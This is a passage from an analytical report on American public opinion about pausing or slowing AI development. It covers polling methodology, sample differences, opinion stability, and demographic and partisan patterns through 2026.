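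GovAI ran a randomised test in its 2018 survey, though on military AI rather than a slowdown. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that all respondents first read that an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article chosen at random. An article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China barely changed people's views. One that warned of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk led to a 27% drop in agreement that the US should invest more in military AI.

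The comparison group had also read about Chinese spending on AI weapons, so the experiment measured only what the pro-investment article added. The article's weak effect therefore doesn't prove that the China argument is weak. The survey is also more than eight years old. No pollster seems to have published a stronger test, which would randomly assign people to hear the China argument, a reply to it, both or neither, and then ask everyone about the same pause.

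When the research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages on small groups in August 2026, some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the US regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their worry about China is a reason to oppose a slowdown by the US alone, but it may also be a reason to support a joint one.

Answers about working with other countries also depend on the format of the question. In May 2026 Fox News (2026) asked voters whether the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and 51% chose coordination while 49% chose acting independently. A month later AIPI presented arguments for and against working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 55% were in favour and 26% opposed. Support was similar, but far more people chose acting independently in the first poll than opposed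 cooperation in the second. Many people who prefer an independent policy may not mind some shared standards.

### The same questions, two samples

In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute gave its AIMS questionnaire to two groups of Americans. It recruited 1,099 people through Ipsos and other panel companies, as in earlier years, and 1,510 through Prolific, using the website's "Representative Sample" setting. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of the Ipsos sample and 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Answers to 82% of the questions differed between the samples by more than chance would explain.

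The difference between the Ipsos and Prolific samples is large enough to reverse a trend. The Sentience Institute found 58% support for this ban in 2021 and 62% in 2023, and the Ipsos figure for 2024 continues that rise. If the institute had switched to Prolific in 2024, it would have reported a fall of five points.

Prolific's users knew more about AI than the Ipsos respondents did, and more of them had talked with a robot or AI (64% compared with 29%). They were also more liberal, less religious and much less likely to have a high income. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in results came from demographics and experience with AI, and found no characteristic that reliably accounted for much of it. On an index of caution about sentient AI, all of these characteristics together explained less than 8% of the gap. Ordinary weighting therefore could not have made the Prolific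 results match those from Ipsos.

The Rethink Priorities poll also used Prolific, and its statistical adjustment for demographics would not have removed a difference of this kind. It found 51% support for a pause, nine points below YouGov's balanced version. The two AIMS samples also differed by nine points, so the sample alone could account for the gap. The match may be a coincidence, since the AIMS comparison dealt with a different proposal and took place more than a year later.

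The Ipsos figure of 66% may not be the correct one. The Ipsos sample matched the census more closely, but it too came from commercial panels rather than random selection. Its respondents also scored higher on every index that Pauketat and colleagues compared, including concern for AI welfare and fear of AI. In earlier AIMS surveys, people who scored high on one of these two tended to score low on the other. A greater tendency to agree with survey statements could raise both scores, and may have raised the 66% too. It can't explain all the differences, because some questions used a slider instead of asking people to agree or disagree. A probability-based panel could show which sample was more accurate.

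AIPI's June 2026 poll has similar limits. Its respondents came from opt-in panels supplied by the company Cint, and AIPI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks instead of removing them. AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size (1,007 people). The margin is larger because heavy weighting made the sample about as precise as a random sample of 540 people. It does not account for any bias in who joined the panels.

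### Polls with a sponsor

Many polls about slowing AI come from groups that want a particular answer. AIPI and the Future of Life Institute favour restraint. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. In a section headed "How to use this data", the America's New Majority Project points out that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions.

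AIPI has a stake in the outcome of its polls, but its figures can be checked against those of Pew, which has no stake and asked a similar question in the same month. AIPI found that 56% were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited than concerned. Pew found 52% and 9%. Both of AIPI's figures were higher, probably because its middle answer was "totally neutral" while Pew's was a mixture of concern and excitement. AIPI's respondents therefore do not seem unusually hostile to AI. On safety versus speed, 69% of them favored safety review, which is lower than the 80% who favored safety rules in a Gallup poll sponsored by a group devoted to American competitiveness.

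AIPI also cites a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated some of AIPI's questions word for word and got similar results. That is reassuring about AIPI's fieldwork, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so both could share the same errors. Because the wording was the same, the test also couldn't show whether the questions were slanted.

Sponsors influence which questions people answer and which results get publicity. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) publishes its full question wording, so readers can compare its summaries with the results. AIPI's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) says a data centre with safeguards wins "majority support". That option won 73% against a data centre without rules, but only 47% against no data centre at all. A heading in AIPI's report says every oversight measure it tested cleared 65% among Republicans, but 62% preferred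 required review of AI models to voluntary review, and 61% preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones.

News coverage does not always check polls independently. Jones's article in Semafor was an exclusive, and TIME had exclusive access to a poll about whether the US should race China "unconstrained by domestic regulations". Few people would choose a race without constraints, so a large majority against it is unsurprising. Readers of such stories need the full questionnaire to see what the alternative was, what respondents had read beforehand and whether they could say they weren't sure.

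## How stable and how considered are these opinions?

Some national poll results on AI barely change from year to year, but hardly any published survey shows whether the same people keep the same opinion. Most Americans seem to have a real inclination towards caution but much less firm views on any particular policy, including a pause. In a small study from April 2023, only 24% said "yes" to a pause when they could also say "maybe", and the share rose to 39% after a single article or video.

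### Stable totals and changeable people

Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and 52% in June 2026. It is tempting to conclude that almost nobody changed their mind. But if as many people become concerned as stop being concerned, the total stays the same however many of them there are. When support is *p₁* in one survey and *p₂* in the next, the share of people who switched must be:

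at least |*p₁* − *p₂*|, and at most the smaller of *p₁* + *p₂* and 200% − *p₁* − *p₂*

Based on Pew's figures, anywhere from 2% to 98% of people could have changed their answers between polls. Support was 69% and 67% on two similar pause questions asked in April 2023 and August 2025, so anywhere from 2% to 64% could have changed theirs. The upper limits are absurd as estimates, but they can't be ruled out from the totals alone. A pollster has to interview the same people twice to narrow the range.

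The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960 in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions each time. The totals changed little, yet many individuals switched sides between interviews. Real changes of mind accumulate, so people's answers should match less well after four years than after two. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, they matched about equally well over both periods. Converse concluded in 1964 that many respondents had no opinion on the matter and were answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

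John Zaller's gentler explanation, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), is that people hold many half-formed and conflicting ideas about an issue and answer with whichever come to mind first. In this account, their answers mean something, but a recent news story or the previous question can change them. Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, blamed much of the switching on vague questions. That objection applies to AI polls too, because "a pause on some kinds of AI development" could mean different things to the same person in different weeks.

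Non-attitudes, or answers from people who have no real opinion, can make a majority look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 67% of a sample say they support a pause, but 30% of the sample have no opinion and answer anyway. If those people answer at random, half of them say yes and contribute 15 points. The other 52 points come from the 70% who do have an opinion, so 74% of that group support the pause. But if everyone without an opinion says yes to be agreeable, only 53% of the people with an opinion support it.

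A second interview would expose people who answer at random, because about half of them would change their answer, but it would miss people who tend to agree with any statement, because they would agree again. Detecting them requires opposing statements, such as the AIMS pair on supporting and opposing regulation that slows AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* reverses the scores on the "oppose" statement and averages them with the scores on two "support" statements, which only partly corrects for this tendency to agree. Someone who strongly agreed with all three would score 7, 7 and 1, an average of 5 on a seven-point scale, and would look like a mild supporter of a slowdown.

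### Six years of tracking

The most detailed record of overall opinion comes from Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University. From 2020 to April 2022, Jones asked Americans every week how strongly they opposed or supported the development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average never fell below the midpoint of 4 in any of the 82 surveys. In mid-April 2022 it was 4.48, with a margin of error of about 0.36. If the true average had been 4.48 throughout, a week below 4 would have been rare, so the results are consistent with overall opinion having hardly changed.

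Jones started a daily survey on 18 April 2024. Each day, software recruits 11 new people through Prolific and asks how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a scale from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had responded. The average was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30.

Support rose before it fell, so comparing only the start and end of the data understates how much it moved. Jones fitted two straight lines to the data and found a turning point around 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks. Support was rising by 0.41 points a year until then and fell by 0.98 points a year afterwards. Over the 13 months after the turning point, it fell by about 1.1 points, slightly more than the step from "somewhat agree" to neutral.

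The published margins for the 30-day averages are about 0.05 points, which looks too small for 330 people. Judging by the comparison of men and women in the same data, individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the margin should be nearer 0.18. The margin for the difference between the two averages would then be about 0.25. The drop of 0.53 is twice that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

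Gallup's annual surveys show a similar turn. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell up to 2025, then rose in 2026. Yet Pew's total moved by only two points in the year to June 2026, while support in the daily series fell steadily. Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so the small change in its total is weak evidence that opinion in general is stable.

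Jones concluded that the rapid development of AI has "not yet" produced a desire to pause it. The survey can't establish this because it included no question about a pause, and someone who supports further development may still accept a temporary halt. The survey's statement also invites agreement, which probably raises the average. Jones predicted that if the recent decline continued, the average would reach almost exactly zero in December 2026 and turn negative in 2027.

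Because the respondents are different each day, the series can't show which people changed their minds. But the written explanations that about 6,000 respondents gave for their choice offer a clue about why answers changed. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold per year. This fits Zaller's account, in which news coverage gives people new ideas to draw on when they answer, but it doesn't show that worries about water and electricity caused the decline.

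### Asking the same people again

In the most promising re-interview study of opinion on AI, Dreksler and colleagues returned in 2023 to 775 people GovAI had surveyed in 2018. Their first results do not compare each person's answers between the two years.

That comparison could be skewed, because people still on YouGov's panel and willing to take part after nearly five years, as the 775 were, may have more settled views than those who dropped out. The question about careful management would also be a poor test. Agreement was so high, rising from 83% to 91% in the full samples, that at most 26% of people could have moved into or out of agreement. The 2018 question about developing AI would be better, because opinion on it was much more divided.

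The AIMS survey offers a rougher test because it included two versions of a question about a six-month pause. One first quoted the technology leaders' fears, and the other first quoted critics who expected "enormous social and economic benefits" from AI research. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) report 69.1% support after the leaders' view and 65.9% after the critics' view. Apparently the same people answered both versions. If so, most supporters' answers did not depend on hearing the case for a pause, though some people may have repeated their earlier answer to be consistent, or skipped the introduction.

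Some switching would be normal even among people who had thought about the question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two small studies in which participants judged the same moral scenarios several times. In the larger analysis, of 52 people, most gave the same answer more than 90% of the time across all the repeated scenarios. But on the controversial scenarios, individual stability ranged from 50%, which is what random choice between two answers would produce, to 100%. A pause is controversial too, so a re-interview study that found one in ten people switching would not prove that those people had no opinion.

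### After an article, a talk or a briefing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, measured support for a pause before and after people saw a news item. In April 2023 it recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, in groups of 50. Each group read or watched one item about the dangers of AI, from outlets including CNN, Time and Fox News. The participants said whether AI labs should pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The average results were:

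| Answer | Pause by labs: before | Pause by labs: after | Government moratorium: before | Government moratorium: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24% | 39% | 22% | 35% |
| Maybe | 37% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| No | 39% | 27% | 44% | 31% |

The Existential Risk Observatory initially found fewer people in favour of a pause than against, whereas Rethink Priorities, in the same month and on the same website, found 51% support and 25% opposition. The Observatory's "maybe" option is probably the main reason for the difference, although its question was also more specific and its results are unweighted as far as its write-up shows. Many people who "support" a pause in an ordinary poll may only be willing to consider one.

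The 15-point rise in "yes" answers is less certain than it looks. The Existential Risk Observatory describes no control group that saw an unrelated item. Participants answered the same question immediately before and after a warning, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The Observatory did not report whether the change lasted. The number of participants is also unclear, because the write-up lists seven news items, which would require 350 people in groups of 50.

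The groups were also too small to rank the items. After the CNN and CNBC items, 54% supported a pause by labs, but with 50 people the margin of error is about 14 points. One of the Fox News groups became slightly less favourable. The liberal slant of Prolific's users affects the 24% and 39% figures more than the change between them, though liberal users may also respond differently to the news.

Among participants who supported a pause by labs, the share who wanted the government to enforce it grew from 70% to 80% after the news items. The items therefore seem to have strengthened some supporters' views as well as adding new supporters, at least for a few minutes. Among all participants, the average stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the news item.

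A more recent study shows whose views are easiest to change. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about the danger of superintelligence. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments and questions to him before the audience asked its own. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

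| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Thirty-five people changed their answer, 29 upwards and 6 downwards, so the net movement of 23 understates the switching by about a third. The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not rise more simply because they started lower. Zaller's account would predict their larger rise, since an hour of argument adds proportionally more to the ideas of someone who has few.

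These people chose to attend a talk about human extinction, and their average estimate was already about 50% before it began. The speaker co-wrote the study, which had no control group or later follow-up. Kestin and Soares did not ask about a pause, and people who come to see AI as more dangerous do not necessarily support one. The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, even though most of the arguments they had heard came from one side.

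If newcomers are the easiest to persuade, opinion should become firmer as people hear more about AI. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) reports that nearly half of Americans had heard a lot or a great deal about AI by August 2025, up from just over a third a year earlier. But people can hear about chatbots at work without hearing arguments about a pause, so many may still be new to that debate.

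The Program for Public Consultation briefs respondents on a proposal, shows them the strongest arguments for and against it, and then asks for a decision. Experts from both sides check the material. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a government test that AI programs would have to pass before anyone used them for decisions such as hiring or lending. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against such regulation convincing, and 77% to 84% found the arguments for it so.

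In the end, 79% favoured the test, so at least 38% of respondents must have favoured it despite finding any one of the opposing arguments convincing. These people had weighed an objection and still kept or formed their view, which is strong evidence against non-attitudes. Support for the test was also stable, having been 81% in the Program for Public Consultation's March 2024 survey. Support for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control fell further over the same period, from 81% to 74%.

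The survey asked people to decide only after presenting the arguments, so it can't show how many changed their minds because of the briefing. It also asked about safety tests rather than a pause. People already know safety tests from medicines and cars, and the tests let development continue, so support for a pause might hold up less well against good counterarguments. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the same programme, reports agreement between the parties on AI policies among more than 40,000 people surveyed in 2026, but the programme chose to ask about those policies because both parties had favoured them in earlier surveys.

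### How much people think about AI

Most Americans worried little about AI in their daily lives when Rethink Priorities surveyed them in April 2023. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects on them and on society, 21% a fair amount, and about 7% a lot or more. The survey did not ask about other issues, and people may worry just as little about most of those.

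Worry has since grown. Rethink Priorities put the question to about 5,600 adults in its Pulse survey between February and April 2025, and 56% worried a little or not at all while 29% worried a fair amount. That leaves about 15% who worried a lot or more, twice the share in 2023. Most of the rise had happened by the previous Pulse survey, in July–September 2024.

Rethink Priorities also calculated how often a randomly chosen person from its 2025 survey would report more worry than a randomly chosen person from an earlier one. A result of 50% would mean no overall difference. The result was 59% against April 2023 and 51% against mid-2024. The surveys had different respondents, so these results don't show how many individuals became more worried. Rethink Priorities nevertheless interprets the figures for 2023 as the share of adults who worry more than they would have then.

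People can hold firm opinions about something they seldom worry about, and their answers about AI are more consistent with one another than random answers would be. In the April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities found more support for a pause among people who worried more or thought extinction more likely, and more opposition among people who expected AI to do more good than harm. In the daily tracking survey, Jones found that people who were less willing to take risks also tended to be more cautious about AI. Support for further development rose by 0.2 points with each step towards greater willingness on the 11-point risk scale, or two points across the whole scale.

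The opinions are less consistent on the details. The Pulse survey asked roughly half of its respondents to rate several positions on AI from −3 to +3. Some rated both a statement that AI poses significant danger and one that put present ethical problems ahead of more speculative harms. Campaigners treat these as rival positions, but Rethink Priorities found that people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. It suspects that both statements capture a general concern about AI's risks. Some people's tendency to agree with any statement may contribute, but it can't explain everything, since those who agreed with these two tended to reject a statement in favour of accelerating AI.

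Rethink Priorities warned in its 2023 report that AI was new to most respondents and that its questions might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions", answers that don't reflect a real view. Its later results suggest that this warning was overstated for general caution about AI, which correlated with related views as expected and changed little between the two Pulse surveys. The warning still seems to apply to specific proposals such as a pause.

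### The events of September 2026

In September 2026, executives and researchers at AI companies publicly urged governments to slow the AI race. Asking the public the same question shortly before and shortly after could test how firm opinion was, but most repeated questions with published results were last asked too early for this. Pew's latest figure on concern is from June, and the survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* ended on 19 July.

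In the Annenberg surveys, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68% between the survey that ended in March 2026 and the one in the summer. Over the same period, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Opinion on these local projects may have changed more than the general demand for regulation because people were still learning what a data centre would involve.

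The best available figure for the weeks after the September appeals began comes from AP-NORC, which found on 24–28 September that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov had found 65% in late May. The two polls treated undecided people differently, and adjusting for that makes the September figure lower than the May one. The polls show no sign of a large jump, but differences between the pollsters could hide a change of a few points.

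The daily survey by Jones is better suited to settling the matter, because it uses the same wording every day and is due to run until at least June 2027. It surveys 11 people a day, so comparing the 30 days before an event with the 30 days after could detect a shift of about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. The decline already under way amounted to roughly that much every three months.

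## Which members of the public want AI slowed, and is the issue becoming partisan?

In almost every group of Americans that pollsters report separately, most people think AI is moving too fast. Women are more cautious than men in nearly all surveys. Older people were the most supportive of restraint in 2023, but young adults have since turned against AI. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to support a pause in April 2023. In 2026 Democrats were 5 to 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast, depending on the poll, though the two groups still largely agreed about keeping AI under human control.

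### Women and men

In February 2026, 68% of women and 58% of men told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. The margin of error for that difference is about 3 points. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), which reports the April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, estimated that opposition to a pause was about one and a half times as common among men as among women.

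Unfamiliarity doesn't explain much of women's greater caution about AI. Women were 11 points less likely than men to use chatbots in 2024, but by 2026 they had nearly caught up (47% compared with 50%) and were still more cautious. However, men are more likely to use chatbots daily and to have heard a lot about AI.

Women don't seem to fear superintelligence more than men do. In the 2023 poll they were less likely than men to expect AI to become more intelligent than people. The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, yet they also doubted that AI would overtake humans and were less likely than younger people to think it might cause extinction. Many supporters of a pause must have had reasons other than fear of superintelligence.

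### Young adults

Young adults became more negative about AI between 2023 and 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. That share was 10 points below the national figure in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%, and the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

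Other polls from 2026 disagree about whether the young are now the most negative group:

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: AI will affect society negatively | Random | 48% (under 30) | 35% (65 and over) |
| Pew Research Center: AI will affect me negatively | Random | 37% (under 30) | 28% (65 and over) |
| YouGov: AI will affect my life negatively | Opt-in | 32% (under 45) | 38% (45 and over) |
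| AI Policy Institute: more concerned than excited | Opt-in | 41% (under 35) | 73% (65 and over) |

Young adults are more negative than older adults in the random samples but less negative in the opt-in samples. Gallup, which recruits its panel at random as Pew does, also found young adults more negative. Differences in the questions and age bands may partly explain why the results conflict. Still, the random samples are probably more reliable, because opt-in panels are known to be least accurate for adults under 30, and people who sign up for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology.

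Part of the age gap in Pew's survey exists because older people are more often unsure. On AI's effect on society, 21% of people aged 65 and over weren't sure, compared with 8% of those under 30. Among people who gave a view, 52% of the younger group and 44% of the older group expected a negative effect. Excluding the unsure therefore narrows the gap from 13 points to 8.

Despite their gloom, young adults are no more likely than others to say that AI is moving too fast. Pew found that between 61% and 65% of every age group said so. In YouGov's polls, the young were slightly more content with the speed. In early May, a third of adults under 30 thought it was about right, the most of any age group, according to YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 50% of voters under 35 preferred mandatory government review of powerful models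 to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

### Education, use of AI and worry about jobs

The 2018 and 2020 surveys found graduates much more favourable towards AI than people with less education. This gap does not seem to extend to views on policy. In the 2023 AIMS survey, education made no detectable difference to support for slowing or banning AI.

People who use AI a lot can still think it is moving too fast. Seven in ten Asian Americans use chatbots, compared with about half of all adults, and they are the only racial or ethnic group in Pew's survey more likely to expect AI to affect them positively (41%) than negatively (20%). Yet about six in ten or more of them say AI is advancing too quickly, a share similar to that of other adults.

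Worry about jobs is common, but none of these polls shows how closely it correlates with wanting a slowdown. Comparing age groups gives little sign of a link. In YouGov's early May poll, young adults were more likely than older ones to worry that AI would replace jobs they depended on, but they were also the most content with the pace of AI. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), cited in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it, though only among people who knew more about technology.

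### What predicts support when other things are equal

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,098 people in the 2023 AIMS survey. They used a regression to separate the effects of overlapping characteristics, as Zhang and Dafoe had done for the 2018 survey.

They gave each person two scores from 1 to 7. The slowdown score, mentioned earlier, averaged responses to two statements in favour of slowing AI and one against, which was reverse-scored. The ban score averaged support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. People who scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

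The predictors were also averages of several answers. Trust in government was mostly a belief that governments have the power to regulate AI effectively. Trust in companies included whether developers put safety before profit and can control what they build. Trust in AI covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing systems. Perceived risk combined the belief that AI is likely to cause human extinction with the belief that it may harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations. The full model was:

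support = β₁ × trust in government + β₂ × trust in companies + β₃ × trust in AI + β₄ × perceived risk + personal characteristics + error

Each β is measured in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a typical distance from the average. A β of 0.5 means that when two people differ by one standard deviation on that predictor and are alike on all the others, their support differs by half a standard deviation on average. The researchers added the predictors in stages:

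| | Slowdown: trust added | Slowdown: risk also added | Ban: trust added | Ban: risk also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | Not included | +0.49 | Not included | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

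Personal characteristics alone, including age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI, explained only 8% of the variation in slowdown scores and 6% in ban scores. How risky someone thinks AI is therefore predicts their policy views far better than their age, sex and politics do. In the full model, people who rated AI about 1.6 points higher on the seven-point risk scale scored about 0.8 points higher on slowing AI.

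The stages understate how much perceived risk matters, because trust was entered first and any variation that both could explain was attributed to it. Perceived risk has a simple correlation of 0.60 with slowdown scores and 0.64 with ban scores. Squaring these shows that risk by itself would explain 36% of the variation in slowdown scores and 41% in ban scores. Adding all the other predictors raises those figures by only about 10 and 5 percentage points.

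People who trusted government more were not noticeably more supportive of slowing or banning AI, since both simple correlations are close to zero. These people also tend to trust companies and AI, which lowers their support. Trust in government has a positive effect only when comparing people with the same level of trust in companies and AI. That effect shrinks to less than 0.1 when the model uses a single question about trust and leaves out the questions about governments' power to regulate. Support may depend less on whether people trust the government than on whether they think regulation can work.

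Women still scored higher than men on both measures after these adjustments, though trust accounted for about half of the gap on slowing AI and a third of the gap on bans. Older people's greater support for slowing AI almost vanished after adjusting for trust, which suggests that they supported it largely because they trusted AI and its makers less. The age gap reappeared after also adjusting for perceived risk, so older people must have seen less risk than their low trust would suggest. This fits their scepticism about extinction in the Rethink Priorities poll.

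People who came across AI more often were less keen to slow it (−0.16), but that difference also disappeared once trust was included. (The published table gives +0.16 for exposure in the full model, which looks like a misprint because it repeats the entry for trust in government.)

This was a single survey, so it can't show that perceived risk causes support for a ban. Someone who already dislikes AI may agree that it is dangerous and that it should be banned. People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably strengthens the link too, because agreement always counted as perceiving risk or supporting a ban. The slowdown score, which included a reversed statement, had a somewhat weaker link with perceived risk.

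### Party differences from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 AIMS survey, conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did (+0.11), but political orientation made no difference to support for slowing AI. The difference on bans was no longer statistically significant after controlling for perceived risk, so conservatives seem to have favoured bans more because they saw more danger.

Elsey and Moss found no party difference on a pause in April 2023, but Democrats were more supportive of a federal agency for AI. They suggest that some respondents imagined a voluntary pause by companies, which people who dislike government intervention would not object to.

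Later polls give figures for each party. In June 2024, TIME reported identical results for the two parties on whether to take a "careful controlled approach". YouGov (2026) repeated its pace question in late July 2026. In September, according to Common Dreams, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Overall, 68% supported it.

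| Date | Pollster or source, and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | TIME: careful approach rather than moving as fast as possible | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov: AI development is too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| 10–11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% | 1 |
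| 10–11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute: mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| 25–27 July 2026 | YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| September 2026 | Common Dreams: the pause-and-ban bill | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow: AI in the US is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Much of the apparent widening of the party gap down the table comes from differences in the questions asked. The party gaps in the two September polls differ by 13 points. The AP-NORC poll that Labow described found the widest party gap on pace, but similar shares of Democrats and Republicans in it said that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be high priorities for the government.

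Party differences also varied by question in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. Its report calls them "negligible" and says the widest was 11 points, on export controls, which Republicans favoured more. But the poll's data-centre question had a 14-point gap, with 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans choosing no local data centre over one with no AI rules.

The parties can disagree even more about international cooperation. In May 2026, a Fox News poll found that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. A pause that depended on a treaty might split the parties more than a domestic one.

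### Is there a trend?

YouGov's polls from late May and July come closest to showing a trend in views on pace, because both asked about AI "advancing too quickly." The gap between the parties widened from 5 points to 12. But each party makes up only about a third of the sample, and the change in the gap combines the sampling errors of four percentages. The margin of error for that change is about 11 points, so the 7-point widening could easily be chance. The 10-point fall among Republicans slightly exceeds its margin of about 8 points and is worth watching, but with three political groups, one is fairly likely to show an unusual change by chance.

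The further increase to 22 points in September is about the most that chance alone could explain (the margin of error is roughly 10 points), and the pollster and wording also changed. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have led some people to judge the country's government. Before the poll, President Trump had opposed slowing AI, arguing that it would give China an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Some Republicans may have followed his lead, and some Democrats may have reacted against it.

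Repeated questions about other attitudes give firmer evidence that the parties have changed places. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, compare the shares of each party with little or no confidence in two institutions:

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
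| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

The reversal in the first row probably has more to do with who was president than with AI. Joe Biden was in office for the first survey and Donald Trump for the second, and people tend to trust a government led by their own party. The reversal had already happened by March 2025, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, according to Mahoning Matters. The second row is harder to explain this way, though some people may associate the AI companies with the Trump administration.

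General concern about AI has shifted in the same direction. Since 2021, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the shares were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of Pew's analysis. Rethink Priorities found little difference between demographic groups in everyday worry about AI in April 2023, but in early 2025 it found that Democrats were the most worried and Republicans the least.

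Democrats have become more wary of AI relative to Republicans, and that change began before the arguments of autumn 2026. But this does not show that a pause has become a partisan policy. Most Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar bill, though respondents may not have known who its left-wing sponsors were. Democratic politicians had not united behind a pause either. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was leading a House bill for a moratorium on data centres, but that her chief of staff would not comment on halting AI technology itself.

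Questions that ask people to judge the government are especially poor evidence of whether the issue is becoming partisan. According to ScienceBlog, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI. In January 2024, when Biden was president, 75% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate it, according to an AI Policy Institute poll cited by Public Citizen (2026). The questions were worded differently, but Republicans may also be less inclined to criticise inaction by a Republican president.

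Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict AI regulation, but that party had no significant effect after adjusting for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. That result doesn't settle whether the issue is partisan, because ideology and party are so closely connected in the United States that adjusting for one removes much of the other. If liberals want regulation and conservatives don't, the issue divides the parties even if party has no significant effect in the regression.

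### What would settle the question

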